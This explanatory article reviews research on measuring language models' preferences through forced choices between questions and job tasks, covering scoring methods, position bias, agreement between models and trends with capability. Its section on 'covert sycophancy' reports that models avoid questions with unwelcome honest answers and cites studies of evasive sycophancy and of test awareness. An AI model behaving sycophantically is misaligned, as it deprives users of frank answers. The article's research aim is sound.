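# Do language models share the same preferences, and do those preferences strengthen with capability?

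## What a preference is in a language model, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, and that its developer then trains further to behave as an assistant. Researchers have begun to study models' preferences by showing them pairs of questions and telling them to answer one from each pair. Over several hundred pairs, a model usually chooses some kinds of question far more often than chance would predict. Models from different companies often show similar patterns. Whether they share preferences in any interesting sense, and whether those preferences strengthen as models improve, depends a good deal on what counts as a preference and how researchers turn choices into numbers.

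Most of the evidence comes from two studies. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between described states of the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked.

For the purposes of both studies, a preference is a stable tendency to choose one option over another. It is defined over many trials, so a model that picks A over B in 80% of them prefers A. "Stable" means that the tendency survives changes that should not affect the choice. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the prompts into six other languages, adding typing errors and swapping the option labels. They found that the models' rankings stayed highly correlated.

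This definition does not involve feelings. Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and Mazeika and colleagues use "utility" in the decision-theory sense of a number that records a ranking. A preference is also different from advice. If a model recommends nursing over estate agency to a school-leaver, its answer concerns the school-leaver's prospects and doesn't show which of the two jobs the model would pick to work on. The distinction is not always sharp, because a model that picks the world with less poverty may be giving the moral opinion it would give any user who asked.

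Ability is the hardest thing to separate from preference. A model can alphabetise a list perfectly and still choose some other task every time, but choice data can confuse the two. A weak model may lose track of two long job descriptions and answer with whichever letter came first, and an analyst could mistake this poor reading comprehension for a lack of strong preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preference and decision error separately, using fifteen choice tests adapted for language models, ten of them established instruments. Its statistical model assumes that the chance of picking an option rises exponentially with the option's value (the Boltzmann rule), and adds a fixed chance of a lapse, in which the language model picks at random among the options. This distinguishes a model that has clear values but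 often lapses from one with faint values. Neither of the two main studies has a lapse term, so if weaker models simply make more mistakes, both methods will tend to show them as having weaker preferences.

### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, which are what they actually choose when the choice has consequences. Paul Samuelson based a theory of consumption on revealed preference in 1948. People's stated and revealed preferences often differ. For example, a shopper might tell an interviewer that she would pay extra for fair-trade coffee and then buy the cheaper bag.

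Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as measuring stated preferences. The model reads two descriptions of the state of the world and must reply with a single letter to choose between them. The chosen outcome is not carried out, so researchers can ask about asteroid impacts and interest rates as easily as about a coffee mug.

It is less obvious what a revealed preference would be in a system whose actions are nearly all text. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) gave three commercial models 23 base prompts, most of them about general principles, and treated the answers as stated preferences. They then placed each principle in concrete scenes and treated the models' choices there as revealed preferences. One base prompt is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenes, the model controls a self-driving car that will hit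 five pedestrians unless it swerves, and swerving kills one person in the first version and two in the second. The share of answers that followed a given principle changed between the general question and the scenes by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Wang and colleagues reject the label "revealed". They argue that the car is hypothetical and that a model would not plausibly infer it was facing the choice, so both halves of the experiment collect stated preferences. That seems right. Some of the base prompts are also not about the model's own preferences. One is about whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when they choose a partner. In the matching scene, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 and has to choose between Veronica and Flora. A model can consistently hold that people in general care most about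 looks and still pick the higher earner for Peter. Gu and colleagues measured how far a change of context moves an answer, which is worth knowing but is a different quantity. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses "revealed" in much the same way as Gu and colleagues, for choices in 3,000 written moral dilemmas. Comparing the gap between stated and revealed preference across papers therefore requires checking which meaning each paper uses.

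In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the model writes its choice on the first line of its response and then does what it chose in the same response. They justify calling this revealed preference by pointing to incentive-compatible experiments in economics, where participants do best by choosing honestly. For example, an experimenter might offer a volunteer a long series of pairs of gambles and announce that she will draw one pair at random at the end and play out whichever gamble he picked. Because he doesn't know which pair will count, a false answer on any of them could leave him with the gamble he likes less, and gains him nothing. Wang and colleagues replace the payout with the work itself, so a model that picks the question it prefers less has to answer that question.

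One weakness of the analogy is that the model is still prompted to state a preference. For questions, the wording is "Which question do you prefer to answer?" For job tasks, the model is told that it will receive one of two tasks and that the researchers would like to know its preference before they assign one. This reads like a survey about an assignment somebody else will make, until the last line tells the model to begin the chosen task. Only the experiment on shorter and longer versions of one task avoids the word "prefer" and instructs the model to pick a task to complete. Wang and colleagues grant that the model begins by stating its preference, but argue that the work that follows makes the choice a revealed one. Volunteers in economics experiments also announce their choices in words, so the wording alone does not refute the argument. But a model could give the same reply it would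 have given to a survey, and then do the work because it was instructed to. Running the same pairs with and without the work would show whether having to do the work changes the choice. Wang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

It is also unclear whether a model loses anything by making a wrong choice. Economists trust money to keep a volunteer's answers honest because he values it for reasons unrelated to the experiment. A model that answers a dispreferred question loses no money or free time, and carries nothing over to the next trial. The only possible penalty is having to do the dispreferred task, and whether that is a penalty to a model is close to what the experiment set out to establish. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it is. Models were offered outcomes they had ranked highly in forced choices, and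 their work was no better than when they were offered low-ranked outcomes or nothing. This shows that a high rank in a choice experiment need not act as an incentive. The result does not bear directly on the design of Wang and colleagues, because a promised outcome is not a task that the model will actually perform.

On job tasks, the model does only part of the work, because Wang and colleagues cut its response off after 300 tokens (word fragments), or a few short paragraphs, to save money. They point out that the model isn't told about the limit, so it chooses as though it would have to do the whole job. However, the prompt mentions that any reference files would come later, which a capable model might take as a sign that nobody is waiting for the finished product. The researchers acknowledge that recent models often recognise when they are being tested, but they think this matters less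 for their experiments than for most, because few of the pairs have an obvious right answer.

These choices can fairly be called "revealed" preferences in a modest sense, because the researchers observe what the model does as well as what it reports. But the choices lack the guarantee economists have that a false report would have left the chooser worse off.

### From choices to scores

Both studies use forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options, A or B. *Mind the Gap* compares this format with a looser one that also allows the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Forced choice yields a usable result on almost every trial, but when the model is indifferent it still has to pick, and that pick looks like any other. A single trial is therefore very weak evidence of a preference, and stronger evidence comes from how often the model picks an option and over which alternatives.

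The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses, so researchers vary it. Wang and colleagues randomly assign the two options to positions A and B on each trial. Mazeika and colleagues show the model each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and average the results.

The next step is to turn the choices into scores. Wang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking contestants from pairwise contests. Every option gets one score, and the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores. To this they add one number for each language model, a position term. If a is the score of the option in first position, b the score of the option in second position and p the position term, then

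P(first option wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + p)))

When the scores are equal and p is zero, the probability is one half. A positive p helps the first option whatever it is, and a negative p helps the second. A computer searches for the scores and the value of p that make the observed choices most probable. A small penalty on large scores stops the search from running off to infinity when an option wins every contest. (With two options on the menu, the Boltzmann rule is this same formula without the position term.)

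The raw scores are easier to read as Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. Multiplying them by 400/ln 10, about 174, converts them. If one option leads another by d points, its odds of being chosen are 10^(d/400) to 1. A lead of 200 points gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, or 76% of trials, and a lead of 600 gives about 32 to 1, or 97%. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 50 points to every option would not change any prediction.

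In a hypothetical experiment, a model chooses between two tasks at a time from a set of three: writing a short program, summarising a contract and alphabetising a guest list. Each pair appears many times, in both orders.

| Pair (X against Y) | X wins when shown first | X wins when shown second | Lead of X, Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program against contract | 85% | 64% | 200 |
| Contract against guest list | 76% | 50% | 100 |
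| Program against guest list | 91% | 76% | 300 |

The program beats the contract 85% of the time when it is listed first and 64% when it is listed second. A win rate of 85% means odds of 5.7 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 300 points, and 64% corresponds to 100 points. The program's lead is the midpoint, 200 points, and being listed first adds 100 points to an option's lead. The other two pairs show the same effect. The leads also add up, because the program leads the contract by 200 points, the contract leads the guest list by 100, and the program leads the guest list by 300. Centred on zero, the scores are +167 for the program, −33 for the contract and −133 for the guest list.

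Real data never fit this neatly, so the fitted scores are the closest available approximation. If the model had chosen the guest list over the program in most trials, its choices would have formed a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce.

Real data are also much sparser. In the study by Wang and colleagues, each question is compared with only nine others, one from each of the other categories, and each job task with eight. The comparisons fall into 20 separate groups with none between groups, so only the penalty on large scores determines the relative scores of questions in different groups. A score for a whole category pools 180 comparisons and is much more reliable than the score of any single question.

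Mazeika and colleagues use an older relative of Bradley-Terry, the Thurstonian model, in which the value of each option is a bell curve. The curve has a centre μ and a spread σ. On each trial the language model behaves as if it drew one value from each option's curve and chose the larger, which gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to a given point. Suppose two centres lie one unit apart and each curve has a variance (σ²) of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), a win rate of 84%. With variances of 2 the same gap gives Φ(0.5), or 69%. A Thurstonian fit can thus record that a model chooses steadily when a coffee mug is on offer and erratically when a carbon tax is, which a Bradley-Terry fit cannot. The price is two parameters for every option where Bradley-Terry needs one. The two formulas trace curves of nearly the same shape, so the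 choice between them is unlikely to explain any large disagreement between the studies.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to pick the first or the second option regardless of its content, and in some models it outweighs everything else. Among the models Wang and colleagues tested, the bias was strongest in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on job tasks, with a position term of 964 ± 90 Elo points. When two tasks are equally attractive, that means odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first. A task with a 600-point advantage would still lose about nine times in ten if it came second. In 720 trials between evenly matched tasks, the model would pick the second about three times. The position term can remove the bias from the scores but cannot recover the information lost to it, so any conclusion about this model's job preferences must rest on the few trials in which it departed from the bias.

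The pull varies in direction as well as size. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 leans towards the second job task by 639 points. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, leans towards the second option on questions and the first on job tasks. Models that reason at length before they answer show a smaller pull, averaging 94 points on questions and 101 on job tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for models that do not. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model consider both options more fully.

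Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as a model's way of expressing indifference when the format forbids a tie. For example, when GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it answers "A" in both orders, but it picks the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000 and the car in both when the sum is $1,000. They also found, across many models, that averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities predict choices better. Both findings are consistent with indifference, but also with a constant bias towards the first option, which would decide the choice only when the options are close in value and would be removed by averaging.

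The disagreement matters because the studies can draw different conclusions from the same behaviour. Suppose a model favours one task by a true lead of 200 points and has a position pull as large as that of Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over both orders, it would choose the favoured task in 50.5% of trials. Mazeika and colleagues would record this as near-perfect indifference, while Wang and colleagues would subtract the pull and report a preference of 76%. Position bias also increases the number of cycles in a model's choices, which affects any claim about consistency.

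### The two main studies

Each study presents one set of options to many models and fits scores for each model separately. It then compares the scores across models and tests whether the results are related to a measure of general capability.

| | Mazeika and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of preference | Stated | Revealed, in the sense that work follows the choice |
| Models | 23 (18 open, 5 proprietary) | 20, from 10 providers |
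| Options | 500 described outcomes | Task lengths, 200 questions, 180 job tasks |
| Treatment of order | Average of 10 answers in each order | Random order, with a position term |
| Capability measure | MMLU | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, far too many to test at 20 answers each. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their scores to 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. They started with random pairs, then favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted scores and had appeared in few earlier comparisons, because another answer would be most informative there. They checked the fit on separate, randomly drawn pairs.

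They also note a weakness that can affect comparisons between models. Their prompts describe a change in the world without specifying what the world was like before. A model that assumes a cure for cancer already exists may put a low value on the news that cancer has been cured, and its score would then differ from another model's because of a difference in beliefs rather than preferences. They report little distortion in practice.

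Wang and colleagues ran three forced-choice experiments. In the first, each model chooses 900 times between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 10 or 20 temperatures. The second uses 900 pairs of questions drawn from ten categories, nine from the question-and-answer website Quora and one of synthetic questions. The third pairs job tasks across nine sectors of the economy, for a total of 720 pairs. These tasks come from GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations.

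The two studies also tested different models. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and all their models date from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. Because many newer models score close to the maximum on MMLU, Wang and colleagues used an index that combines several benchmarks. Their models range from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 12, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each score 57. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, so applying any trend with capability from these older, weaker models to current ones is extrapolation.

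## Which kinds of question models prefer to answer

Wang and colleagues built their question experiment from a public release of 537,360 Quora questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, labelled 40,000 of them by type, topic and effort. In a second pass, it removed those it classified as harmful, hard to answer or wrongly labelled. A human reader then drew questions at random from the remaining 34,405 and rejected any with bad grammar, unclear phrasing or a very niche subject, until each of nine categories had 20.

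The nine categories are concept explanation, troubleshooting, how-to guidance, comparisons, factual lookup, hypothetical scenarios, relationship advice, recommendations and ethical judgments. The researchers added a tenth category of 20 synthetic "leisure" questions. The 900 pairs include 20 from each of the 45 possible pairings of categories.

Nearly every model ranked leisure questions first, often by hundreds of Elo points. Concept explanation and troubleshooting came next. Requests for recommendations and for ethical judgments had strongly negative scores in all 20 models. The gap between a model's top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points, which means the model would choose the top category over the bottom one about 97% of the time.

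A negative score means only that the model chose those questions less often than the average question in this set. It does not show that the model would rather not answer them, because the prompt had no option to decline both questions.

Each category also covers a wide variety of questions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's safety and performance, describes a similar experiment with 3,600 tasks, in which several Claude models picked one task from each pair and completed it. High-stakes ethical dilemmas were among the 20 highest-rated tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also one of the 20 models that ranked ethical judgments low in Wang and colleagues' study. In one of the top tasks for Mythos Preview, an employee had evidence that a drug company had under-reported events in a clinical trial, and wanted a structured ethical analysis because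 reporting it could put about 340 innocent colleagues out of work. A typical Quora question about ethics is probably a single line about nobody in particular. Anthropic found that its models tended to choose harder tasks, and interprets this as a preference for substantive over trivial work. The low rank of ethical judgments on Quora may therefore have more to do with the questions' lack of detail than with their subject. The comparison is loose, because many other ethical tasks may have ranked below the top 20.

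The ranking is also based on a single wording of the prompt. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and Kleinberg, 2026) found that preferences between numbers, baby names and fictional cities could vary radically with seemingly unimportant changes to the question. Preferences between tasks seem to be more robust. A model has little reason to prefer one baby name to another, so a small change in wording can change its choice, whereas a proof and a shopping recommendation differ in many ways. When Anthropic reworded its prompt for Mythos Preview, most of the new rankings correlated with the original at between 0.73 and 0.89. One of these versions was more casual and did not ask the model to do the task it chose, so having to do the work apparently made only a moderate difference. The exception was a prompt that asked which task would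 be most helpful, which lowered the correlation to 0.48. The broad order of the Quora categories would probably survive a light rewording, but it should not be read as an order of helpfulness.

### The leisure questions

The leisure questions came from essays that the models wrote on subjects of their own choosing, 20 per model. Llama 3.3 70B turned essays into Quora-style questions that could have prompted them. To make the questions look human-written, the researchers gave Llama real Quora questions to imitate and randomly varied the length, grammar and capitalisation. For example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a chatty, lower-case question about why scientists are only now discovering so much about them.

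Wang and colleagues define leisure-seeking as a preference for tasks whose ideal answers match what models write when they can write about anything. They collected the subjects models chose under that condition and then found that models like to be asked about those subjects, so the result partly follows from the definition.

The finding is still informative, because a model could write about fungi when nobody has asked for anything but choose to help with a broken printer when somebody does. The two ways of observing the models gave consistent results. But the category pools material from the same 20 models that later ranked it, so its first place is weak evidence of a preference shared by models in general. The researchers warn that these questions may not generalise to other model families.

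A second problem is that a language model wrote all 20 leisure questions and people wrote the other 180, so a general preference for model-written text would look the same as a preference for leisure. The leisure questions' casual style should, if anything, have counted against them, since the models otherwise favoured well-written questions and the human reader had already removed ungrammatical questions from the human-written set. A better control would have Llama write questions in the same mix of styles from ordinary answers about printers and recipes. If the models also preferred those to the human-written questions, the preference would have little to do with leisure.

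### How closely models agree

Agreement between two models means the Spearman rank correlation between their scores for the same options. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the options separately for each model, takes the difference between the two ranks of each option, squares the differences and adds them up. If the sum is D and there are n options, then

ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. Here are two hypothetical models that rank five categories:

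| Category | Rank in model X | Rank in model Y | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept explanation | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Troubleshooting | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Factual lookup | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommendation | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Ethical judgment | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The models disagree about which category is best and which is worst, but no category's rank differs by more than one place between them.

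Wang and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings of the ten categories, across all 190 pairs of the 20 models. At that level, two models typically place a category a little under two ranks apart. The leisure category accounts for some of the agreement. If both models in such a pair rank leisure first, dropping it leaves the other rank differences unchanged and lowers the correlation to about 0.72 over the remaining nine categories. Most of the agreement therefore does not depend on the synthetic leisure questions.

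When the researchers rank single questions, the median correlation between models falls to 0.63. Noise must cause part of the fall, because a question's score rests mainly on nine choices, while a category's score rests on 180, over which luck largely cancels out. Noise could also explain the whole fall. If two models' true correlation on single questions were 0.79, and repeating the experiment on either model gave question scores that correlated at 0.8 with the first set, the expected correlation between the two models would be about 0.79 × 0.8, or 0.63.

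Averaging also hides real disagreement. Two models can both favour concept explanation while one would rather explain inflation and the other photosynthesis. Wang and colleagues do not report how repeatable the question scores are, so it is unclear how much of the gap is noise and how much is this kind of disagreement. The figure of 0.63 also includes agreement about categories, because two models that both like concept explanation will tend to rank all 20 of its questions highly. Subtracting each category's average before comparing the models would show whether they also agree about which questions they prefer within a category.

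Even one model's ranking can be an average of several. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), seven open-weight models repeatedly compared city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. A mixture of several rankings predicted each model's choices better than a single ranking did. Some pairs of models agreed overall but disagreed once their component rankings were separated, and the reverse also happened. If the same is true of Quora questions, a correlation of 0.79 describes the models' average behaviour but may not describe any particular set of trials.

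A rank correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers one item to another. Suppose one model scores three categories at +300, 0 and −300, and another scores them at +30, 0 and −30. The rankings are identical, so the correlation is 1, but the first model picks its favourite category over its least favourite in 97% of trials and the second does so in only 59%. High agreement among the 20 models therefore means that they rank the categories in a similar order, but their preferences may differ in strength.

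Models don't always agree this closely when they judge the same material. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026), 11 models valued the same pieces of information for the same objectives, and for most pairs of models, the valuations correlated at between 0.20 and 0.60.

It is harder to say whether 0.79 is high compared with agreement among people, because Wang and colleagues did not give them the questions. Most people might also rather explain how something works than recommend a product to a stranger. If so, the models could be reproducing a common human ranking. If people's rankings varied widely, the models' agreement would be more surprising. In a similar comparison, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose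 the life they would prefer for themselves. Researchers could make the same comparison with the 900 Quora pairs at modest cost.

All the questions were also in English, and preferences may vary with language. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that 27 of 44 models asked to pick a word answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. The same prompt in other languages produced a different favourite in each, such as "sun" in Russian and "cat" in Japanese. Picking a word is a much slighter choice than picking a question to answer, but the result suggests that models could agree with each other in every language while their shared preferences differ between languages.

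### Which features of a question matter

Categories describe questions only coarsely, so Wang and colleagues also analysed 514 questions by 15 features, such as how well written a question is and how much expertise it requires. Each feature has two to four levels. They fitted a number for each level rather than a score for each question, and added the numbers for a question's levels to get its score. The effect of a feature is the change in score when a question moves from that feature's reference level to another level and its other features stay the same.

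The last column of this table shows, for each of the four main effects, the chance that a model would choose a question with that feature over an otherwise identical question at the reference level.

| Feature | Comparison | Effect, Elo points | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ceiling (how helpful an answer could be) | High against low | +204 | 76% |
| Harm risk | High against none | −120 | 33% |
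| Uncomfortable truth (how unwelcome an honest answer would be) | High against low | −310 | 14% |
| Obscenity | Explicit against none | −463 | 7% |

The models also favoured questions that were well written or had a distressed tone and, to a lesser degree, those that suggested a sophisticated asker. They slightly avoided questions specific to one culture. The first two rows of the table fit Anthropic's results from its 3,600 tasks, where a language model's ratings of helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of what Anthropic's models chose. Preferences about tone may be less durable. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that this model, unlike earlier ones, showed no aversion to tasks presented coldly or contemptuously.

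These effects are only as reliable as the labels, which the same 20 models produced. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It averaged 0.57 over the 15 features. The models agreed well about obscenity and cultural specificity (0.82 each), less about uncomfortable truth and harm risk (0.57 each), and even less about the helpfulness ceiling (0.42), where two models gave a question the same label only 61% of the time.

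The obscenity labels are reliable, but about 94% of them were "none". The largest effect in the table therefore depends on roughly 30 questions' worth of labels, some of which were only "mild".

Because the annotators disagreed, the researchers used each model's own labels to explain that model's choices in their main figures. As a check, they repeated the analysis with the most common label among the 20 models. Across 660 effects (33 non-reference levels in each of 20 models), the two versions correlated at 0.64. The broad pattern held, with uncomfortable truth, obscenity and harm risk still at the bottom, but the size of an effect in a particular model depends considerably on who did the labelling.

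The two versions differed most on explicit obscenity and high uncomfortable truth. Wang and colleagues think this strengthens their case, because a model avoids a question that it considers uncomfortable even when other models do not. That is a reasonable interpretation, but whatever makes a model avoid a question might also make it label the question as uncomfortable, in which case the label would not be the cause of the avoidance. Consensus labels are therefore a safer basis, since any one model has little influence on them.

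### Covert sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy in the usual way, as a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. Wang and colleagues argue that the −310 effect reveals a new form. Earlier models learned to praise users because human raters rewarded praise. Current models, they argue, praise less openly but still avoid displeasing the user, by choosing a different question when the honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy and add that a helpful and honest model would have no such aversion.

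The avoidance is large, appears in all 20 models, and remains after the change to consensus labels. It therefore seems reliable, but the explanation for it is much less certain.

One reason for doubt is that the annotators labelled questions for "honesty tension", which the researchers renamed "uncomfortable truth" when they wrote up the results. The two ideas overlap, but a question can put honesty in tension with something other than the asker's feelings. An honest answer about a political dispute might offend people outside the conversation, and an honest answer about a medical symptom might require more confidence than a model should have. An annotator could fairly mark both questions as high in honesty tension, even if the asker would welcome a frank reply.

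The choice of features adds to the problem. The original list had 22 features, including how sensitive a question is and how much pressure it puts on the answer to hedge. Neither is among the final 15, because the researchers dropped features that overlapped strongly with others or had badly distributed labels. Their effects do not disappear when they leave the list. If sensitive questions also tend to be high in uncomfortable truth, the −310 includes whatever aversion models have to sensitive subjects in general. The final list also has no feature for the type of question, so part of the effect could be a dislike of ethical judgments or relationship advice, where unwelcome answers are presumably common. (It could equally be that unwelcome answers explain why models avoid those categories.)

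The models favoured questions with a distressed tone, which makes a simple aversion to emotionally difficult conversations a less plausible explanation. This gives the sycophancy reading some support, because it suggests that the models are avoiding the content of the answer rather than the mood of the asker.

Still, the models in the experiment don't flatter or spare anyone, because whoever sent the prompt gets a full answer to one of the two questions. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes behaviour closer to sycophancy in the usual sense. Models replied to opinions from a Reddit forum for unpopular views. In many replies that took no position, the model avoided judging the user's claim by discussing only the least contested part of the post, which the researchers call evasive sycophancy. To get comparable evidence for the Quora questions, one could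 give models the uncomfortable ones with no alternative and check whether the answers are less frank than they should be.

It is also only partly true that open sycophancy has become hidden. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, researchers asked 45 models to settle choices such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow, sometimes adding a phrase that invited agreement. Newer models resisted when the user sounded confident, but nearly all the models still went along with a tentative suggestion.

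*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to calling language models sycophantic, because a sycophant seeks personal advantage and a language model has no interests to advance. For open sycophancy, this is mainly a dispute about vocabulary, because researchers can measure excessive agreement without assuming a motive. The objection has more force against covert sycophancy, which researchers cannot identify from the model's choice alone. The data are the same whether a model skips a question to avoid displeasing the asker or because the topic is sensitive.

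An experiment could separate the two by changing whom the honest answer would upset. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, adapted the forced-choice method in a similar way, framing tasks to benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. They found that Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, preferred helping the user to helping a third party by 1.57 on their scale. After they trained a copy on documents that described AI users as exploitative, the preference shrank to 0.15. Such choices can therefore depend on whom a task serves and on what a model has learned about its users. An equivalent test for covert sycophancy would keep the subject of a question fixed and vary whether the honest answer would upset the asker or a stranger. If the aversion comes from a tendency to avoid displeasing the user, it should be much weaker when only the stranger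 would mind.

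## Which occupations models prefer to work in

The job tasks in Wang and colleagues' third experiment come from GDPval, which OpenAI built to measure how well models do paid professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. It includes up to five occupations per sector, chosen for having the largest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. OpenAI has released 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each of the 44 occupations.

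GDPval was designed for experts to compare a model's work with a professional's. Wang and colleagues used only its task requests, which they turned into choices between two tasks. They kept 20 tasks per sector, drawn at random where a sector had more, and paired each one with a task from each of the other eight sectors, for a total of 720 pairs per model. The model then began work on the task it chose, up to the 300-token limit.

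Professional, Scientific and Technical Services ranked highest and Real Estate ranked lowest. This table shows the results for six of the nine sectors, with the occupations that Patwardhan and colleagues placed in each. The other three sectors are Government, Information and Wholesale Trade.

| Sector | Score | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, Scientific and Technical Services | Positive, highest | Software developers, lawyers, accountants and auditors, computer and information systems managers, project management specialists |
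| Manufacturing | Near zero | Production supervisors, purchasing agents, shipping and inventory clerks, industrial engineers, mechanical engineers |
| Health Care and Social Assistance | Near zero | Registered nurses, office supervisors, health services managers, nurse practitioners, medical secretaries |
| Finance and Insurance | Negative | Financial managers, customer service representatives, securities sales agents, personal financial advisers, financial analysts |
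| Retail Trade | Negative | General and operations managers, retail supervisors, pharmacists, private detectives |
| Real Estate and Rental and Leasing | Negative, lowest | Property managers, counter and rental clerks, estate agents, brokers, concierges |

The sector names can mislead because Patwardhan and colleagues assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, so pharmacists and private detectives count as retail. A negative score for Retail Trade might come mostly from the detectives' tasks rather than shop work. Similarly, the top sector includes lawyers and accountants, but two of its five occupations involve computing and could have raised its score.

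### Agreement between models

Models agree less about jobs than about questions. The median Spearman correlation between two models is 0.53 for the nine sectors, compared with 0.79 for the ten question categories. At 0.53, two models typically place a sector about two and a half ranks apart. Agreement is higher on questions partly because nearly every model ranked the leisure questions first, and the job tasks have no equivalent category.

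Several pairs of models had correlations near or slightly below zero. This is weak evidence that those models have different preferences, because nine sectors are very few to rank. Two unrelated rankings of nine items would correlate above 0.35 or below −0.35 about a third of the time, so two models that moderately agree could easily show a correlation of zero.

Wang and colleagues also found that weak models tended to agree with each other, as did strong models. They suggest that the two groups may have been trained differently, or that some preferences appear only in more capable models. Random error is not a good explanation. Several of the weakest models have a large position bias on job tasks, which makes their scores less precise, but imprecision should lower their agreement with all other models, including weak ones.

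For individual tasks, the median correlation between models is 0.46, only a little lower than for sectors. This is surprising because a task's score is based mainly on eight choices and a sector's on 160, so task scores should be noisier. If repeating the experiment on the same model gave task scores that correlated at 0.8 with the first set, the correlation between models, corrected for this noise, would be about 0.46 / 0.8, or 0.58. Sector scores contain some noise too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but models may agree about tasks at least as well as they agree about sectors. That would make sense if they were responding to task features that occur in every sector.

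### Software development and capability

For one occupation, software developers, Wang and colleagues used several measures of capability to test whether more capable models gave its tasks higher scores. The table shows the Pearson correlation for each measure, which indicates how closely the relationship between capability and score follows a straight line.

| Measure | Number of models | Correlation with software-developer score |
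|---|---|---|
| Release date | 20 | 0.33 |
| LMArena rating (users vote between two models' answers) | 20 | 0.37 |
| LMArena rating, adjusted for style | 20 | 0.41 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 20 | 0.47 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16 | 0.58 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 15 | 0.68 |

All six correlations are positive, so stronger models probably favour these tasks more, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.7. The correlation of 0.68, from 15 models, is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. The two highest correlations come from fewer models because some had no published score on those measures, so the differences between rows may partly reflect which models were missing.

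The coding index is not the best predictor of whether models choose programming tasks, although one would expect it to be if programming skill caused the choice. However, the coding index and the general Intelligence Index rank these models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97), so it is impossible to tell from 20 models which kind of ability matters.

The score for software developers is also based on very little data. GDPval has five public tasks for the occupation, and Wang and colleagues may have used fewer, so each model made at most 40 choices. For an occupation with four tasks and 32 choices, chance alone gives a margin of error of roughly ±120 Elo points, and position bias widens it.

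### Occupation or task

With only four or five tasks per occupation, it is hard to tell whether a model prefers the occupation itself. The tasks also cover only part of each job, because GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on communication between people. These make up much of an estate agent's day. The remaining tasks are mostly paperwork, which a model could avoid without having any view of estate agency. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks' many other features, rather than the sector, could explain the choices.

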